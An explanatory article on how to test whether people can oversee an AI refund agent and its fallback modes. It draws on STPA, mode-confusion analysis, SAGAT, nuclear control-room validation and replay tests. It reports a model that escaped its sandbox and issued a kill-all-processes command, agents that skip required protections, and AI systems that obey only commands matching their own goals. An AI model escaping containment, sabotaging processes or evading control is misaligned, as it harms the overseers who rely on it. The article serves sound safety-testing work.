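| Time to correct diagnosis | Minutes from the start of the fault until she names its cause | Clerks who never find the cause have no time to record |
| Successful intervention in time | Share of faults she contains before the deadline | A lucky guess counts as a success |
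| Workload | Her own rating of the effort, and how fast she answers a simple side question | A clerk who has stopped checking has an easy hour |
| False interventions | Share of correct refunds that she blocks | A clerk who blocks nothing has a perfect score |

Average diagnosis times can be misleading. Suppose nine out of ten clerks find the cause of a fault with one display, taking eight minutes on average, and only four out of ten find it with another, taking five minutes on average. The second display looks faster because its average leaves out the six clerks who failed. The share of clerks who find the cause within a set time, such as 15 minutes, gives a fairer comparison.

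Measuring workload is useful mainly as a warning that the clerk may miss more faults later. Two displays may produce the same catch rate in a one-hour test, even if one tires the clerk so much that she would start missing faults in the third hour.

### Analysing the command on paper

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to look for faults on paper first. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out a method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in a 2018 handbook. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. An accident can happen even if every component works as designed, because the commands and feedback between them fail to keep the system within safe limits.

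*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts STPA to systems that contain AI. STPA has four steps.

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that can lead to them. The retailer wants to avoid paying the wrong people, and the dangerous condition is an agent that can pay while its data are wrong.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who sends commands to what and which feedback comes back.
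3. Take each command and list the ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each of them.

The third step uses four standard prompts. Applying them to the command "enter fallback" leads to requirements that the retailer can build in and then test.

| Way in which the command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | Each clerk assumes that another has already ordered the switch | The screen shows who ordered a switch, or that nobody has |
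| Somebody gives it when it does harm | A clerk restricts a healthy agent in the week after Christmas, and the queue outgrows the staff | Clerks can hold one type of refund without restricting the whole agent |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A clerk shuts the agent down before holding the 60 refunds that are still pending | The payment system holds pending refunds before it accepts a shutdown |
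| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The restriction expires while the database is still wrong | The agent's power to pay returns only when people restore it |

In the fourth step, Barrett and colleagues separate unsafe orders from sound orders that the system doesn't carry out properly. An unsafe order often results from a wrong *process model*, the beliefs about the system that the person in control relies on to make decisions. Mode confusion is one example. A sound order can fail because the payment system checks the agent's permissions only when the agent logs in. A more troubling cause they list is an AI system that has its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals.

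As a demonstration, Barrett and colleagues analyse a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages and flags bomb plots. They warn that staff could take a failing agent out of service too late, or put it back because they wrongly believe it is safe. They expect mistakes of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI system can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

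The paper covers only a simple arrangement in which people directly control a system that contains AI. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, automated controllers and malicious insiders. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods, and they acknowledge that no such method is guaranteed to find every hazard. For the refund agent, the analysis is only as complete as the control structure the analyst draws. If she doesn't know that the agent can start sub-agents, none of her four prompts will lead her to them.

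### Comparing the machine with its display

An engineer can also check by analysis whether the display will ever show the wrong mode. In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method that requires a description of the machine's modes and the events that change them, a description of the modes as an operator would infer them from the display and the manual, and a list of the differences between modes that matter for the operator's task. A program then follows both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and searches for cases where the machine's mode and the mode the operator would infer differ in one of the listed ways.

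Suppose the refund agent has three modes: normal, paused and propose-only. A clerk changes the mode with buttons on her screen, and the screen updates when she presses one. An engineer has added a timer that ends any pause after an hour so that a forgotten pause doesn't keep customers waiting overnight, but the timer doesn't update the screen.

Three agent modes and three screen labels make nine combinations. The events in this design can produce four of them.

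| Agent's mode | Screen | Event that leads there | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Start, or a clerk restores normal operation | Yes |
| Paused | Paused | A clerk presses "Pause" | Yes |
| Propose-only | Propose-only | A clerk presses "Restrict" | Yes |
| Normal | Paused | The timer runs out | No |

If the clerk had paused the agent at 11:30 instead of restricting it, and then gone to lunch, the agent would have started paying again at 12:30 while the screen still showed "Paused". By 1:00 it would have issued 60 refunds, six of them to the wrong accounts, at a cost of £240.

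Degani and Heymann call such a combination an *error state*. This one has two other defects that their method looks for. The screen offers a "Resume" button, which has no effect on the agent because it is already running, and lacks a "Pause" button, which the agent would obey. If the clerk presses "Resume" at one o'clock, the screen changes to "Normal", and an investigator who looks afterwards will find that the screen and the agent agree.

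If the timer also updated the screen, the program would find no disagreement, but the agent would still go back to paying refunds without anyone deciding that it should. The display check can't detect this problem because it tests only whether the operator's picture is correct. STPA can, because it includes checking whether the restriction ends too soon. A better repair is for the timer to move the agent from the pause to propose-only mode and show the change, so that customers get answers again but the agent still can't pay anyone.

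These proofs depend on the model. *HIFuzz* (2023), a paper about testing how people interact with small drones, notes that formal methods help find shortcomings in interfaces but are only as good as their assumptions. It warns that in a new field, models of how people will use and misuse a system are unlikely to be complete or correct. An engineer who forgot about the timer when writing the program would forget it in the model too. A correct label doesn't help a clerk who isn't looking at it, and reading it may not be enough. On Flight 447, one of the pilots read the change of control law aloud from the display, but the crew still lost the aircraft.

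### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

The retailer needs to watch clerks work to learn what they notice. It can give them a copy of the payment screen with invented customers, let the agent run, and plant faults without telling the clerks what to expect or when. The tester knows exactly when each fault began and what caused it, which nobody knows in a real incident until much later.

A clerk's actions reveal only part of what she understands. She may hold all refunds because she has found the database fault, or because she is nervous. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests her understanding directly. The tester freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks about the situation at that moment. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that the questions should be clear, relevant to the task and easy to mark right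 or wrong. It also explains that the method detects differences better when the freezes come at random times than when all the questions come at the end.

For the refund clerk, the questions could follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | Question | Correct answer at 12:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Can the agent pay a new refund now? | No |
| Understanding | Which drafts may have a wrong account number? | Those for customers whose records changed at nine |
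| Foreseeing | What will happen at 13:00 if you do nothing? | The 60 pending refunds will start to go out |

A clerk who gets only the last question wrong needs a better warning about pending work, not a bigger label for the mode.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, found stronger evidence for SAGAT than for any other measure of situation awareness. SAGAT was more sensitive and predicted performance better than methods that ask questions while the work continues, such as the Situation Present Assessment Method. But the meta-review notes that this evidence comes from a few reviews that may not be independent, and it cites a criticism of how one of them combined its results. Averaging only statistically significant correlations tends to exclude small ones, which makes the average too high.

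Versions of SAGAT also differ in quality, because each setting needs new questions. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* rates several of them. Scores on one version predicted about half of the variation in observers' ratings of the team's work, but the review rated the quality of that evidence very low. In another version, the questions weren't consistent enough with each other to count as measuring one thing.

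Freezing the screen changes the behavior the tester wants to observe. A clerk who has just been asked whether the agent can pay will look for the answer as soon as the screen comes back, and the pause gives her time to think. Testers can reduce these effects by using separate sessions for SAGAT and for timing. SAGAT may also underrate a clerk who doesn't remember a figure because she knows where to find it in two seconds.

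Real incidents can't be paused for questions. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise that paused twice a day while staff officers answered questions on their screens. Even there, whoever wrote the questions needed to know in advance what would happen. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, looked for a replacement that wouldn't interrupt the work. They recorded brain activity in fewer than 30 people for each of two techniques.

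Good situation awareness doesn't guarantee good performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between the two. A clerk may understand the fault perfectly but have no working control, so testers should measure both what she knows and what she achieves.

### How the nuclear industry validates a control room

The most detailed public instructions for such tests come from nuclear power. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) describes what staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission should look for when a company applies to build, license or modify a plant. After checking the displays and controls against written requirements, the applicant must carry out an *integrated system validation*. Real operators run a realistic simulator using the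 plant's own procedures, so the test covers people, equipment and instructions together.

Many of the NRC's criteria guard against a company making its own design look good, deliberately or not. The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design. The participants should be ordinary licensed operators, not trainers, engineers or crews with a reputation for doing well. They should train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. Those scenarios shouldn't be biased towards familiar accidents, easy set-ups or good outcomes. The company also has to try out its methods beforehand on people who won't take part in the real test.

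The simulator should include displays that the scenario doesn't need, because they may draw operators' attention, and reproduce the plant's usual noise, lighting and data delays. The scenarios should cover failed sensors, lost alarms and displays, minimum staffing, shift changes, and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. For a retailer, the shift-change test would include a clerk who arrives at noon, half an hour after the switch to fallback mode.

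For each measure, the applicant has to set a criterion and explain where it comes from. The criterion can be a requirement from an engineering analysis, such as a deadline, or the performance of an accepted existing system. The applicant also has to say which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. If operators don't meet the criterion for a pass/fail measure, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the regulator accepts the design.

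The NRC also wants a margin of error, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test. It wants the test's limits written down too, such as the absence of any conflict between productivity and safety in a simulator. A refund clerk whose bonus depends on speed faces that conflict every day, so the retailer should keep paying the bonus during its tests.

NUREG-0711 assumes a plant that changes slowly and an owner who can afford a full simulator. A software company may change its agent's model several times a year. It can't repeat a full validation each time, but the NRC's rule for modified plants is a reasonable compromise. Under it, a company may skip the validation if a change barely affects people's tasks, but not if the change could alter their workload or make mistakes more likely.

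### A comparison for the refund agent

The retailer wants to know whether its clerks contain faults in propose-only mode about as often as in normal operation. In each one-hour trial, a clerk works at a simulated screen while one fault may occur, and she succeeds if she contains it within 30 minutes. In normal operation, she watches the agent pay refunds, reads complaints and can hold refunds. The fallback trials start in normal operation and switch to propose-only mode after ten minutes, when she begins approving the agent's drafts. They include the switch because she may lose track of the system during it.

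A clerk can't face the same scenario twice, because she would recognise it, so the tester writes scenarios in matched pairs. In one, a database change shifts the account numbers of customers who bought shoes. In the other, it affects customers who bought coats, and the same number of complaints arrives at the same intervals. Half of the clerks get the shoe fault in normal operation and the coat fault in fallback, and the other half get the reverse. Half start in normal operation and half in fallback, so practice doesn't favour either mode. The NRC advises this kind of balancing over random assignment when there are few crews, because chance could easily give one crew all the hard scenarios.

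A live agent may act differently each time, which would spoil the matching. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al.) includes a measure of this variation. If an agent succeeds in a share p of repeated attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The tester can avoid the variation by playing back recorded drafts and messages, as long as the clerk's actions don't require the agent to respond.

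Before the first trial, the retailer has to decide how large a drop in performance it would accept. If it decides afterwards, it can choose a margin that the results happen to meet. Suppose it accepts a drop of up to ten percentage points. The fallback mode passes only if the test rules out a larger drop with 95% confidence. If clerks truly catch a share p of the faults in both modes, and the retailer wants an 80% chance of passing, the number of trials it needs in each mode is about

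n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where δ is the margin. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution, one for the 95% confidence and the other for the 80% chance. With p at 80%, the margin largely determines the cost.

| Largest drop the retailer accepts | Trials needed in each mode |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 50 |
| 10 percentage points | 198 |
| 5 percentage points | 792 |

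Suppose that in 200 trials of each mode, clerks stop 160 faults in normal operation and 154 in propose-only mode. The observed drop is three percentage points, and the data rule out a drop of more than ten, so the fallback mode just passes. With half as many trials and the same percentages, a drop of more than 12 points would still be possible, and the mode would fail because the retailer had too little evidence, even though the clerks performed just as well. Testers often find "no significant difference" in a small study and wrongly conclude that the two modes are equally good.

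The retailer should also set a minimum catch rate for the fallback mode, such as 70% of faults, and a maximum rate of false interventions, such as 5% of correct refunds. Some trials should contain no fault. Otherwise the clerks will soon learn that every trial contains one and look harder than they would at work. Even with fault-free trials, they will see far more faults in a week of testing than in a year of work, so the measured catch rates will probably be too high in both modes. The comparison between the modes is more reliable than either rate, but it would still be misleading if boredom lowers the catch rate more in one mode than in the other.

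If a retailer has only three clerks, each clerk would have to spend 132 hours in the simulator to complete 198 trials in each mode. The company that sells the agent could more easily run the trials with 66 clerks from its various customers, each doing three trials in each mode over a total of six hours. Since one clerk's trials tend to have similar results, the company would need somewhat more trials than the formula gives.

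### What a run of successful drills can show

Many organisations will take the simpler approach of holding drills and counting failures, which can make them overconfident. If operators fail in a share p of incidents, the probability that they get through n drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

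| Drills, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A retailer that runs one drill a month would need two and a half years to complete 30. Even if its clerks passed every drill, they might still fail in as many as nearly 10% of real incidents. One failure in the 30 drills would raise that upper limit to about 15%.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real incidents. If the same three clerks practise the same database fault ten times each, the results are weak evidence of how the fallback would work with a new clerk or a different fault. If the supplier replaces the agent's model halfway through, the results of the earlier drills may no longer apply.

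This limit applies mainly to people, because the retailer can repeat a software test thousands of times overnight. If the payment system correctly refuses 3,000 varied instructions from a restricted agent, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.1%. The retailer can therefore be much more confident in a fallback that leaves people only a few unhurried decisions than in one that needs a clerk to act correctly within minutes.

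### Drills, tabletop exercises and replay

Even a few drills are worthwhile, because a failure can expose a problem that no calculation would reveal. In an unannounced drill, the retailer could plant refunds to its own accounts and see whether anyone notices. The drill also tests whether the phone numbers and logins work and whether the deputy answers when the manager is away. The retailer should record the times when a clerk noticed the fault, ordered the switch and received confirmation, so that it knows which step was slow.

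A real fault may begin during a drill, and staff may dismiss it as part of the exercise. They should therefore treat every fault as real until the organiser tells them otherwise, and the organiser needs a quick way to end the drill.

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an incident without touching the system. A facilitator might announce that it is 11:20, that two complaints match and that the engineer isn't answering her phone, and then ask each person what they would do. The clerk may discover that the finance manager thinks she can call the bank to hold refunds, while the bank expects the call to come from him. The exercise takes an afternoon and puts no customer at risk. But because the facilitator announces the fault, the exercise can't show whether anyone would have detected it, and people tend to assume their controls will work. If somebody at Facebook had asked during an exercise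 how engineers would enter the buildings with the whole network down, the company might have found the problem with its door badges before its October 2021 outage.

A replay uses a past incident as the test. In the simplest version, testers feed the old records to a new monitor and check whether it raises an alert. This gives a clear answer, but it can't show how the agent would respond to a pause or other restriction. To find that out, testers have to rebuild the environment and run the agent again.

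OpenAI tested its new safeguards before it restored access to the long-running model that had escaped its sandbox. It rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In a footnote, the company acknowledges that the model won't necessarily misbehave the same way each time, because of randomness and because the reconstruction is imperfect.

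That admission limits what the result can show. Suppose a company replays five incidents once each, and the model repeats its misbehaviour 40% of the time. On average it will misbehave twice. Even a monitor that misses three-quarters of cases could catch both, by the same calculation as for the drills. There is also an 8% chance that the model never misbehaves, which would leave the monitor untested. A better test would run each incident many times, with the safeguards on and off, and report how often the model misbehaved and what share of those cases the monitor caught. OpenAI did not publish these figures.

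Grading the misses is difficult too, because a dangerous attempt that fails by chance will look harmless if a tester grades only results. One action OpenAI counted as low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and never ran.

A replay can also check that a restriction takes effect and ends as intended. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent proposal for evaluating companies' AI agents, suggests repeating the same action after changing the agent's authority, the evidence or the policy. The retailer could submit the same refund three times: the payment system should pay it in normal operation, refuse it in propose-only mode, and pay it again only after two people have restored the agent's powers. Software can run this test after every update.

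Tests of a fallback mode don't involve the operator unless the testers include her. A good test of OpenAI's new monitor would also measure how often users let a paused session continue when they shouldn't, but the company's account of the replay includes results only for the safeguards.

### Experiments on the oversight of AI agents

Recent experiments cover parts of this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases, although the models had become more capable. To measure how an agent copes with faults, they made its tools time out or return errors, then divided its success rate under those conditions by its normal one. This measure suits an agent that works alone. An agent that stops and asks for help could score lower, because an unfinished task counts as a failure. Agents like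 those that Ma and colleagues observed finishing their tasks without a required protection could score higher. Rabanser and colleagues measure broken rules and the severity of harm separately, and they leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their measures cover only the agent, not the people overseeing it.

Anthropic hid a dangerous command among Claude Code's permission prompts and measured how people responded. An operator might impose such prompts in an emergency, but these testers worked with them routinely. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people notice a switch to a fallback mode, understand what has changed, or catch faults as well after the switch as before.

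A similar experiment could test a fallback mode directly. Half the participants would approve commands throughout. The other half would begin with an agent that works alone and switch to approvals after an hour, with a message explaining why. Both groups would receive the dangerous command at the same point, some time after the switch. If the second group refused it less often, the researchers could freeze a few sessions shortly before the command appears and ask participants whether the agent can still act without them.
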